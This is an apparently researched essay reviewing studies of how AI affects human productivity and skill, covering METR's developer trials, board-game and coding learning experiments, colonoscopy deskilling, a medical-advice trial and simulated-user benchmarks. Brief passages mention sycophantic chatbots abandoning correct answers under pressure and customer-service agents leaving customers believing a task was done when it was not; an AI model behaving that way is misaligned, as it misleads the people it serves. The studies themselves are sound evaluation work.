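|---|---|---|---|
| Eight ordinary tasks | 16 | 16.8 | +5% |
| One task that suits AI | 20 | 2 | −90% |
| All nine | 36 | 18.8 | −48% |

AI nearly halves the developer's total time if he submits all nine tasks, but appears to slow him down by 5% if he holds back the last one. Random assignment can't correct this, because it only balances the tasks that developers submit. Similarly, if the people who gain most from AI don't take part, the experiment measures the effect only on everyone else.

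Some developers were also less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If developers gave up on the longest of these tasks, the finished ones would make working without AI look faster than it was.

Agents made time harder to record because many developers started an agent on one task and worked on something else while they waited. If a developer completes two tasks side by side in an hour and records an hour for each, he reports two hours for one hour of work. If he records only the minutes he spent on each, the total will be right, but he has to remember how he divided his attention.

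Most of these problems make AI look less useful than it is. METR therefore thinks developers likely gained more from AI in early 2026 than in early 2025, but calls its data very weak evidence of the size of the increase.

METR considered several new designs, including one that would assign each developer to use AI for every task or for none. Developers would then have no reason to hold back particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to join. METR also considered running shorter, better-paid experiments, or going back to giving everyone the same task.

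METR tried the last option in a pilot published in November, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a program that trains an AI model. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

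This design avoids both kinds of selection, because participants can't choose the task and nobody has to work without AI. But it only compares one model with another, so it can't show how much either helps compared with working without AI. It also covers a single task whose result is unusually easy to score.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers a whole company. A small team spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing staff. According to the summary in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and METR tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the analysis, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most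 informative. A company's progress isn't the same as the speed of its programmers, but these results make it unlikely that current AI still slows people down in work like this.

### Saving time on work that matters less

Counting the last task in the example above as 18 hours saved assumes that the developer would otherwise have spent 20 hours doing it by hand. He might well have decided it wasn't worth the trouble. Speed is then a poor measure of value, because AI saves the most time on work that people would have skipped without it.

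In early 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how AI affected their speed and the value of their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard for her data. Building it by hand would take far longer, but the dashboard isn't very important to the project.

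Even the lower figures may be too high. Looking back, respondents thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, around the time METR's trial found a slowdown among other developers. METR examined seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could inspect public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial. The sample was also far from representative, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part.

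Imai and colleagues likewise found that users' ratings were a poor substitute for comparing quality with cost. METR suggests asking managers or productivity researchers instead of the workers. Managers and researchers may be less biased, but they also have to imagine what would have happened without AI.

Counting code avoids asking anyone, but like token counts it measures volume. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) tried to work out what this means for a researcher's total output. In his simplest model,

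increase in total output = M^β

where M is the increase in useful code and β is the share of time that researchers used to spend coding. If β is one half and AI doesn't help with anything else, eight times as much code means 2.8 times as much output (8^0.5 ≈ 2.8).

But code written with AI may take more lines to do the same thing. Among ten developers from the 2025 trial, Kwa found that finished changes were somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as long when the developers could use AI. Adjusting for his rough central figure of 1.83 reduces the eightfold increase to 4.4-fold, and the increase in total output to 2.1-fold. Some of the code may also be barely useful. Kwa's best guess is an increase of about 2.5-fold, but others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

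### After the code is merged

Timing a task only until it is finished also leaves out the time spent maintaining the code. Suppose a feature takes 10 hours to write by hand and 2 hours a year to maintain. With AI, it takes 7 hours to write but 3 hours a year to maintain, because the code is harder to follow. A trial would record a 30% time saving. After three years, both versions would have taken 16 hours, and from then on the AI version would take more time in total.

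METR's 2025 trial partly guarded against speed gains that come from lower-quality work. The projects had strict standards, other developers usually reviewed the changes, and code quality was similar with and without AI. In the second experiment, some developers said that their code quality, or the amount of testing and documentation, differed between the two conditions. A company with looser reviews could easily mistake skipped tests for faster work.

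It is unclear how large these later problems are. The Next Web describes code that ships faster, bugs that appear later and maintenance work that accumulates. Shore (2026), in *Measuring AI's Unintended Consequences*, finds strong opinions on the subject but little evidence. He suggests tracking what share of a team's effort goes into new features rather than work such as fixing bugs and dealing with failures. When he ran an engineering department, trends in this figure took three to six months to appear, and he waited a year before trusting them. By then a company may have changed its AI tools several times, so it would be hard to tell which tool caused the problem.

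Shore also reports that the people he talks to widely agree that heavy use of AI produces code humans struggle to understand, but disagree about whether this matters. If AI can maintain the code easily, the extra hours in the example above may never be needed. But somebody still has to notice the AI's mistakes, which is much harder in a program nobody understands. This is a different problem from losing coding skill, because even an excellent programmer can struggle to understand code she has never read.

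The developers in the 2025 trial knew their projects well enough to reject more than half of what the AI suggested. If they had accepted more, they would probably have finished sooner, and both their speed and their acceptance rate would have looked better. A manager could check whether a team still understands its code by inserting a known fault into a test copy of a program the team merged months ago and seeing whether anyone can find it.

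## Results with AI and ability without it: the board-game studies

Someone who gets good results with AI may be learning from it or losing the ability to do the work without it, and her results can look the same either way. A manager's contract summaries could improve from 70 to 85 out of 100 once she has a chatbot, while her score without it drops to 60. Usage records are little help here because they show people using skills they already have, not whether they are forming new ones, as *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out.

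*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (Li, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) measured unassisted performance directly, using two board games. It also looked for behaviour in the chats that correlated with good results later. If such behaviour exists, an evaluator might be able to tell from a chat log who is learning, without testing everyone.

### Two games, with and without an assistant

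In Connect Four, players drop discs into a grid and try to get four in a row. In Othello, players trap lines of the opponent's discs to turn them their own colour, and whoever has more discs at the end wins. Participants took over a game near its end, with a chat assistant to help them, and then played similar positions alone. The 139 people in the Connect Four study played one position alone, and the 111 in the Othello study played two. Another 100 people played all three Othello positions without AI.

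The assistant was GPT-5.5. The researchers gave it a picture of the board and the best next move, so that nobody would do badly just because of poor advice. They told it to coach people but allowed it to give the answer to anyone who asked.

In Connect Four, the score was the number of best moves a person made alone, from 0 to 3. In Othello, it was the person's final disc count, averaged over the two games (32 out of 64 is a draw). The Othello score therefore distinguishes much better between players.

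The researchers wanted people who were new to the game but good at using AI. They excluded anyone who claimed to be a skilled player, and anyone who found the best first move on their own and was confident about it. Participants also had to write a good prompt for an unrelated task, a three-year plan for a cook with a popular video channel. The results may not apply to experts or to people who struggle with prompts.

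Three language models then labelled each message by its function. For example, "What should I do now?" is a request for the solution, and "I think my next move should be a7" is thinking aloud. A message could have several labels, and a label counted if at least two models assigned it. Each person's score for a label was the share of their messages that had it, so someone who thought aloud in 7 of 9 messages scored 78%.

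One of the researchers labelled 150 messages by hand to check the models' labels. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the models' labels agreed with the researcher's at 0.94 for requests for the solution but only 0.62 for thinking aloud. The researcher labelled 65 of the messages twice, and the two sets of labels agreed at just 0.40 for thinking aloud. Random mistakes normally weaken a correlation, so the true link between thinking aloud and later performance could be stronger than the reported one. The mistakes would be a bigger problem if the models were more likely to mislabel a message as thinking aloud when its writer understood the game.

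### Better with the assistant, worse alone

These are the correlations with how well people played alone, all from the Othello study.

| Behaviour during the assisted game | Correlation with score alone |
|---|---|
| Person thinks aloud | +0.36 |
| Person asks directly for the solution | −0.22 |
| Assistant explains the position | +0.227 |
| Assistant gives the next move | −0.243 |

In Connect Four, which had a cruder score, the correlation for thinking aloud was only +0.18. The researchers picked out the first two behaviours from the Connect Four results before testing them in Othello, which makes their Othello correlations more convincing. The two correlations for the assistant's replies were exploratory.

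While people had the assistant, by contrast, those who asked for the solution more often did better (+0.38), and thinking aloud had no clear link with the score (−0.05). Scores with and without the assistant correlated at −0.31, so an employer who ranked these people by their results with AI would have tended to put those who did worse without it first.

The design partly explains this reversal. The assistant could always give the best move, so the surest way to a good score was to ask for it and play it. One participant wrote "where?!" and then "now?" four times in a 68-second conversation. They won with 33 discs but averaged only 24 alone. Another explained why a move looked good, and the assistant replied that it would give away a corner. The participant hadn't realised that diagonal lines count. This player had 41 discs with the assistant and averaged 36 alone. If they had asked only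 for the best move, the conversation could not have revealed the misunderstanding.

People who played Othello with the assistant averaged 27.3 discs, against 21.5 for those who played the same position without AI. In the later games, which everyone played without AI, the group that had used the assistant averaged 0.25 discs more, a difference that could easily be due to chance (95% interval −0.58 to 1.09). People did better only while they had the assistant, but these results don't show that practising with it made them worse at Othello than practising alone.

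Only people who thought aloud in at least 40% of their messages clearly beat the group without AI, by 1.78 discs per game. Even this comparison is a little unfair, because the group without AI includes both attentive and inattentive people, while those who thought aloud most may have been the most attentive from the start.

Participants' impressions of the assisted game were a poor guide to how well they later played alone. Those who scored at or above the median alone had rated their success in the assisted game lower than the others did (2.72 against 3.66 on a seven-point scale). One of the best unassisted players had lost the assisted game by 19 discs to 45 and complained that the assistant was not helpful.

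### Skill, attention and thinking aloud

Li and colleagues tested whether thinking aloud was linked to later performance only because better players think aloud more. They used three measures from before the assistant appeared: whether the person's first move was the best one, how confident they were in it, and how they rated their own skill. Adjusting for all three hardly changed the link. In Othello, the coefficient fell from 0.375 to 0.352 standard deviations. Adjusting for how much people wrote didn't remove the link either.

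However, adjusting for skill works only if the measure of skill is good, and these measures were poor. Among people who played without AI, finding the best first move didn't predict the score in the two later games. The screening had also removed most of the skilled players, which left little variation in skill to measure.

An example shows why this matters. Suppose that attentive people both think aloud more and play better alone, with a correlation of 0.6 in each case, and that thinking aloud itself does nothing. Attention would then produce a correlation of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 between thinking aloud and later performance, the same as in the study. Now suppose the researchers adjust for a weak measure of attention, which correlates with actual attention at only 0.2. It would correlate at 0.12 with both thinking aloud and later performance, so the adjusted correlation would be

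(0.36 − 0.12 × 0.12) / (1 − 0.12²) ≈ 0.35

The adjustment changes almost nothing, even though attention explains the entire link. The real measures had correlations of only 0.02 to 0.15 with thinking aloud and later performance in Othello, so adjusting for them could hardly have changed the result, whether or not attention explained the link.

Li and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their results as associations. They suggest giving people a test puzzle beforehand and asking a random subset to think aloud. Until someone runs that experiment, an employer who tells staff to explain their reasoning to a chatbot may get longer messages without better results.

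### One label, different help

Even among messages labelled as thinking aloud in the Othello study, some drew much more useful help than others. The researchers used software to sort these messages into four groups. In one, people named a move and asked for a verdict, as in "I'm thinking c8, is that any good?" The odds that the assistant named the best move in reply were 6.7 times as high as after other thinking-aloud messages. In another, people asked why something had happened or what would follow from a move, and the odds were less than a quarter as high.

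Both kinds of message contain some reasoning, but the easiest reply to a proposed move is to approve it or name a better one, whereas a "why" question calls for an explanation. The software sorts messages by the type of reply they tend to get, so some difference between the groups was to be expected. The groups also didn't predict how well people later played alone.

A separate test gives better evidence that wording affects the reply. The researchers took real messages, changed the wording slightly and sent both versions to the assistant with the same board and chat history. When they changed questions like "Would a7 be a good move now?" to "What would be a good move now?", the share of replies that gave the answer rose from 46% to 94%. When they turned questions about the next move into questions about the last one, the share that described the position rose from 16% to 94%.

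These effects went in the same direction in four models, but their size varied. With Claude Sonnet 5, the first change raised the share of direct answers only from 15% to 33%. A person who sends the same messages to two chatbots may therefore get explanations from one and answers from the other. This makes it risky to use counts of user behaviour, such as those in the AI Fluency Index, as a sign of learning in a different product.

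### Experiments that controlled access to AI

Two experiments assigned access to AI at random, so they can show whether access itself affects learning. The first took place in autumn 2023 at a large high school in Turkey. According to PsyPost, nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024), Bastani, Bastani and colleagues gave some students a chatbot similar to ChatGPT, others a version designed to tutor, and the rest only their notes and textbook. After practising, all students took an exam without help. KQED reports the results.

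| Help during practice | Practice, compared with no AI | Exam, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% more problems solved | 17% lower score |
| Tutor chatbot | 127% more problems solved | About the same |

Both chatbots would have looked excellent for teaching if judged only by practice results, but one lowered exam scores and the other, a tutor, made no clear difference to them. Random assignment rules out the possibility that scores were lower because weaker students chose to use AI. The tutor gave hints without giving away the answer, which probably protected its users from the loss. But teachers had also helped to design it, so the trial can't show how much of the protection came from the hints.

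In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a similar experiment with adults. They asked 52 mostly junior software engineers to write two features with Trio, a Python library that none of them knew. Half had access to an AI assistant that could write the correct code at any time. Everyone then took a quiz without AI, which they had known about beforehand.

People with AI finished about two minutes faster on average, a difference that could be due to chance. They scored 50% on the quiz, against 67% for those who coded by hand. The gap was largest in debugging (finding and explaining errors in code). Anthropic, where the study originated, suggests that people without AI learned to debug by running into more errors and having to fix them.

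Headlines described both this result and the school trial's as "17% lower", but the school trial's figure is a relative difference, while this one is 17 percentage points, or about a quarter of the score of the people who coded by hand. Engineer's Codex, a software engineering website, puts the gap at 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points.

The researchers also watched screen recordings and sorted 24 of the people with AI by how they had used it.

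| Way of using AI | People | Minutes | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Left all the coding to AI | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Gradually handed the coding over | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had AI find and fix errors | 4 | 31 | 24% |

The 12 people in the top three groups scored 69% on average, about the same as people who coded by hand. This fits the board-game results, where people who contributed their own reasoning did best without AI. As in the board-game studies, participants chose how to use the AI, so those who asked about concepts may already have been more interested in learning. The groups are also very small.

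Counting questions can be misleading. The four people in the bottom row asked the AI more questions than those who left the coding to it, but they wanted it to solve their problems rather than help them understand. They were the slowest and learned the least.

It is unclear why access to AI reduced learning in these two experiments but not in the Othello study. Perhaps people learn so little Othello from a few minutes of play that AI could hardly reduce it. In all three studies, people took the unassisted test soon after working with AI, so none shows whether they would catch up later.

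### Detection rates after AI in colonoscopy

Experts might lose their skills by using AI. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined this at four Polish centres. Its measure was the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) or a cancer. Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancer.

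The centres introduced an AI system that marks suspicious growths on the screen, and switched it on or off depending on the date. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

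On days with AI, the rate was 25.3%. A trial that compared only the days with and without AI would have measured a gain of 2.9 points from AI, although both rates were lower than before AI was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some of the benefit found in earlier trials may come from comparing doctors using AI with doctors whose unassisted performance had already declined.

But the low rate on days with AI is also a reason to doubt that AI caused the drop. Such systems usually raise detection, so if these doctors had become less attentive only when the AI was off, their rate with AI should have been above 28.4%. Something else may have lowered both rates, such as a change in the patients. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on January 1, 2022, in the middle of the second period. This freed the centres to take more people from their waiting lists, and the number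 of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they couldn't adjust for every difference between the two groups of patients or for the doctors' heavier workload.

The two centres with the highest initial rates also had the largest drops, so their early figures may have been unusually high by chance. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per colonoscopy didn't change. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds that the season could also have contributed to the drops. It found no other direct evidence that doctors lose skills after using AI.

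A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. They measured how often the doctors found a polyp (a growth in the bowel) at least 5 mm across.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
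|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The only clear change was the temporary rise among inexperienced doctors. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no clear difference between these doctors' rates before and after AI. The trial lasted well over a year for most of them, so they could have improved through ordinary practice, which might have hidden a loss. That explanation is less convincing for the experienced doctors.

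Both studies could be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once doctors stop using AI. This seems plausible to the extent that the problem is attention. Doctors with decades of experience are unlikely to forget what an adenoma looks like within three months, but they might search less carefully if they get used to a system doing the searching.

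### Where unassisted ability matters

How people perform without AI may not matter much if they will always have it. Copying the assistant's moves in Othello is sensible as long as the assistant is always available and always right. Skills may also shift instead of disappearing. *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* (2026), about AI in software engineering, suggests that professional expertise may move towards system design, understanding context and knowing when to step in.

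AI can also leave people better at their jobs. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) discusses evidence that call-centre workers who had used an AI assistant stayed faster during outages. They may have learned good answers from the AI's suggestions.

A simple calculation shows when a loss of unassisted ability is worth accepting. Suppose that someone used to score 70, and now scores 90 with AI but only 50 without it. If AI is available for a share q of the work, the average score is

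90q + 50(1 − q)

which is higher than 70 as long as AI is available more than half the time. For routine work, it nearly always is. But the average treats every task as equally important, and the tasks people have to do without AI may be the ones that matter most. A surgeon whose system fails in the middle of an operation can't wait for it to come back.

The calculation also treats the score of 90 as fixed, but that score may depend on how well the person notices the AI's mistakes. This is probably the strongest reason to care about unassisted ability. Hamsa Bastani told Knowledge at Wharton that students who use AI as a crutch may not build the skills they need to use it well later. Other AI systems can do some of the checking, as they now do for most permission requests in Claude Code, but people still have to judge whether those systems work.

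Checking AI's work requires only some of the skills that doing the work required. Shen and Tamkin weighted their quiz towards debugging, reading code and understanding concepts, because people need these to supervise AI. Remembering a function's exact syntax matters less if AI writes the code. The largest gap was in debugging, which is more worrying than a gap in remembering syntax would have been.

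Similarly, a manager who uses AI to summarise contracts may never need to write a summary herself. But if she doesn't know that contracts often let a supplier suspend service over late payment, she is unlikely to notice when a summary leaves out that clause. Giving her a summary with the clause deliberately removed would test whether she can catch the omission.

The board-game studies didn't test this kind of checking, because the researchers gave the assistant the best move every time. They could test it by having the assistant occasionally recommend a losing move and recording who refuses to play it.

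## Model scores and simulated users: the medical advice trial

Tests with people are slow and expensive, so developers often avoid them. One shortcut is to test the AI alone and assume its users will do about as well. A company whose chatbot answers 95% of questions about contracts correctly might expect a manager who uses it to be right nearly as often. Another is to have a second language model play the user, so developers can run thousands of conversations overnight.

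*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) compared model scores and simulated users with real people. In the trial, 1,298 UK adults read descriptions of symptoms and imagined having them at home. The ten scenarios ranged from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. For each scenario, participants chose one of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice.

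Three doctors had agreed on the best course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. The researchers counted an answer about conditions as correct if it included at least one from the four doctors' list.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups consulted a chatbot, which ran on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ (a model that searches the internet before it answers). The control group could use anything they would normally use at home, and most used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, such as the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 answers.

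| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one while talking to a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User names one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users (95% interval 1.45 to 2.13). If a third of the chatbot users named one, about 47% of the control group would have done so.

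The models had a smaller advantage in choosing what to do. Alone, they picked the best course of action 56.3% of the time on average, while people using them did so less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group. The trial therefore found no complementary performance on either question.

The 60-point gap in naming conditions probably exaggerates the loss, because the scoring favours long lists. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. If each condition on a list had an independent 39% chance of being right, a list of one would include a correct answer 39% of the time and a list of five 92% of the time. A model that lists many conditions can therefore score very well without identifying the most likely one. This doesn't affect the comparison between chatbot users and the control group, because the researchers scored both groups' answers the same way.

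### Where the correct answers were lost

As the middle row of the table shows, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations on average, 26 percentage points less often than when they had the full scenario. Users named a relevant condition in their final answers less often still, by at least another 34 points.

Let s be the share of conversations in which the model mentions a relevant condition, c the share of those in which the user then names one, and k the share of the other conversations in which the user names one anyway. The share of correct final answers is

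s × c + (1 − s) × k

Since s is 0.69 and the total is below 0.345, c can be at most about 0.5, even if nobody knew the answer without the model (k = 0). So at least half of the users who saw a relevant condition left it out.

To see why, Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Seven of these users mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes in response to a question from the model, but the other nine did not. Patients often don't know which symptoms matter, so doctors ask about them.

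The models also made mistakes. Two users described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room. In two other conversations, the model started with a correct answer and then added wrong ones as the user gave more detail.

Users still had to recognise the right condition when it came up. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Of the conditions that users named at the end, 38.7% were relevant, which is only slightly better than the 34% or so they would have got by picking at random from the model's suggestions. Discrimination loss measures this same difficulty in the reliance experiments.

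The conversations alone can give a wrong impression of how careful a user was. One participant seems to have held back some symptoms on purpose, to check later whether the model's suggestions fitted them. A classifier given only the first message would probably have counted it as a poor description.

### Exam questions and simulated patients

Developers often cite scores on medical exams as evidence that a model is ready to advise people. Bean and colleagues took 236 questions about the conditions in their scenarios from MedQA, a widely used set of questions from medical licensing exams. In 56 of 60 comparisons, the models scored higher on these questions than their users scored in the trial. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users gave a correct answer.

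The exam scores were largely uncorrelated with the human results, so they couldn't reliably show where people did best, which a proxy can do even if it is always too high. The weak correlation may be partly because some of the exam scores were very imprecise. Only six questions dealt with tinnitus, for example, so a single answer could move that score by 17 points. But more questions wouldn't fix the main problem, which is that an exam question already contains the facts a patient might leave out.

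Simulated patients should be a better proxy in this respect, because they have to describe their symptoms. The researchers replaced the participants with GPT-4o, told it to act as a patient without medical knowledge, and had it consult each of the three models ten times per scenario. The simulated patients did considerably better than real people, naming a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and choosing the best course of action 57.3% of the time.

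The simulated patients also poorly predicted which scenarios people would find difficult. For choosing a course of action, a 10-point rise in the simulated patients' accuracy was associated with a rise of only 2 to 3 points in people's accuracy. For naming conditions, the simulated patients' accuracy was unrelated to people's.

One reason may be that ten conversations with the same simulated patient don't vary as much as conversations with ten different people. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the simulated patients chose the best course of action either every time or never. Running the simulation a thousand times would give a very precise estimate of how GPT-4o behaves when playing a patient, but it would not capture the differences between real people.

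### Stronger models and other trials

The trial ran from August to October 2024, and today's models are far better than the three it tested. They may ask better questions and explain their conclusions more clearly. But the models in the trial already did very well when they had all the facts, so further gains in medical knowledge would help users little. The participants also weren't ill. As in the food experiments, they were real people doing an artificial task. Someone who really has chest pain may describe it better, or may panic and describe it worse.

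A larger study suggests that better interviewing can reduce the first of the two losses. In *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), 13,917 Fitbit app users described their own symptoms to one of five versions of a chatbot based on Google's Gemini. One version let the user lead the conversation, as most chatbots do, and the other four gathered more information before giving a final list of possible diagnoses. Clinicians checked the chatbot's suggestions for 517 people who had reported a diagnosis from a healthcare provider, and the versions that gathered more information were about 28% more accurate on average.

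However, Breda and colleagues counted the chatbot as right if the correct diagnosis was among its top five suggestions, and they didn't measure what the users concluded. In Bean's trial, the larger loss came after the model had named a relevant condition. A person given five possible diagnoses still has to decide which to take seriously.

Another randomised trial, *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, measured people's decisions before and after they got advice. The share of correct decisions about what care to seek rose from 53.2% to 64.5% with Ada, an app for assessing symptoms, but hardly changed with ChatGPT (54.8% before, 54.2% after). In cases where people could look after themselves, the share of ChatGPT users' decisions that were correct fell from 16.3% to 8.1%.

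Ada's users were not especially good at telling right advice from wrong. When they were wrong and the app was right, they switched to the correct answer 37% of the time (63 of 170 cases). When they were right and the app was wrong, they kept their answer 72% of the time (21 of 29). These rates, the relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance from the reliance experiments, add up to 1.09, close to the 1 we would expect if users switched equally often whether the app was right or wrong. The users improved mainly because the app was right in most of these disagreements.

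Some evidence suggests that newer models still give advice too early. Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, sent vague opening messages, such as "leg sore maybe pulled it", to three models in July 2026. In 9 of 12 conversations, the model's first reply gave self-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. When a scripted patient complained of vomiting, none of the models first asked about chronic illness or regular medication, although the patient had diabetes and had skipped an insulin injection. A short instruction to ask questions first reduced the 9 cases to 0. Because the patients were scripted, the test can't show how many real people would have stopped reading at the early advice.

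Studies with real patients have also begun. At one hospital, doctors watched Google's chatbot take medical histories from 98 patients. According to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), the doctors never had to stop a conversation under the study's safety rules, but they stepped in to correct or supplement up to six. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the chatbot left patients better informed.

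### Simulated customers and real ones

Simulated users are common in tests of customer-service agents. In τ-bench, a popular benchmark, a language model plays a customer who wants to return a purchase or change a flight, and a program checks whether the agent made the right changes in the company's database. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave the same 165 tasks to 451 people and 31 simulators, all using the same agent.

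The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks when people played the customer. It did better with most of the general-purpose models in that role, completing up to 77.8%. The simulated customers tended to be polite and to give all the details at once, while people left things out and got annoyed. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's.

More capable models weren't reliably more realistic as simulated users. Zhou and colleagues also tried instructing GPT-5-mini to behave more like a person, based on what they had learned about real customers. Some of its habits became more human, but its overall resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point scale.

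People also disagreed with the program that checked the database. They counted 70.6% of the tasks it had marked as failures as successes. Some of these may have been reasonable solutions the program didn't allow for, or cases where the agent rightly refused a request. But a customer can't see the database, so she may also believe the agent has processed her return when it hasn't.

An average success rate can hide large differences between simulated and real users. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, selected 18 τ-bench tasks on which an agent's success rate with a simulated customer ranged from 0% to 100% and averaged 50%. With people in the United States, the same agent succeeded 45.2% of the time. But at a given level of difficulty, the two success rates differed by 15 points on average. With people, the agent succeeded 31% of the time on tasks it had always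 failed with the simulated customer, but only 39% of the time on tasks where its simulated success rate was 60%.

Some of the difference on the hardest tasks is probably due to chance. The researchers ran each task five times with the simulated customer, and an agent with a 15% chance of success will fail all five runs 44% of the time. People would then seem to do better on those tasks even if the simulation were perfect.

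The simulated customer also represented some people better than others. The simulation's average error was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent succeeded on 50.6% of tasks with the first group and 39.4% with the second. A company that tested its agent only in simulation could easily miss that the agent serves some customers worse.

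Simulated users can also react to the wrong things. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) used real ChatGPT conversations in which the chatbot had challenged or endorsed a user's opinion. Among users who replied, 20.5% pushed back after a challenge and 8.2% after an endorsement. A simulator based on OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases. It reacted much more to whether the chatbot was right, and sometimes corrected the opinion it was supposed to hold.

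Many tests of sycophancy use simulated users. If the simulated user objects mainly when the chatbot is wrong, the test will rarely show whether the chatbot gives up a correct answer under pressure. Other simulators had different faults. Two based on Claude pushed back far too often overall, although their responses to challenges and endorsements differed about as much as people's did. Huang used language models to label the messages, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the differences between simulators are a good reason to check each one separately.

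### Recordings of real work

Some recent benchmarks use real participants instead. For *KOLAB*, Hayati, Setiani and colleagues (2026) recorded the screens of 50 professionals from 40 occupations while they worked with AI agents, mainly Claude, on problems from their own jobs. The collection, published in October 2026, contains 115 hours of video and participants' ratings of the collaboration and of the output's quality.

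The recordings show what people did with the AI's work outside the chat. One architect, for example, got a floor plan from Claude, then rebuilt it in a design program, keeping the zones they liked and fixing the storage and circulation. Across 692 outputs, participants used 65.9% as they were, modified 19.1% and rejected 15.0%. In legal work, they modified 41%. Like override rates, these figures don't show whether people made the right choice.

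KOLAB then tests whether AI models can predict these reactions, which a good simulated user would need to do. Their predictions were too optimistic. Gemini 3.8 Flash predicted that people would use 83.8% of the outputs unchanged. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the same prediction for 71% of the outputs that people rejected.

The models also struggled to tell from a video how satisfied a participant had been. Gemini 3.1 Pro predicted an average rating of 4.83 when participants had given the collaboration the lowest rating of 1, and 4.95 when they had given it a 5. GPT-6 Astra did better, but its predictions correlated with the real ratings at only 0.38. Hayati and colleagues tested it on fewer cases because of the cost, so its results aren't fully comparable with the others.

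### Simulation as a first screen

A simulation is most useful for finding faults that don't depend on how the user reacts. Hua needed only scripted patients to show that a model gave advice before asking questions, and that a new instruction stopped this. If a chatbot advises someone with signs of a diabetic emergency to go to sleep, its developer can fix that without recruiting human participants.

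Simulations can also help developers narrow a long list of designs, as long as the simulated user's faults affect all of them about equally. If a simulator makes every agent look 14 points better, the best agent will still come first. Comparing designs this way becomes risky when they require different things of the user, because simulated users rarely give up.

Suppose one medical chatbot asks 2 questions and is then right 70% of the time, while another asks 10 and is right 90% of the time. A simulated patient answers every question, so the second chatbot scores higher, 90% to 70%. If real people have a 5% chance of leaving at each question, 90% of them will finish the short interview and 60% will finish the long one. The first chatbot then gives a correct answer to 63% of people (0.90 × 70%) and the second to 54% (0.60 × 90%).

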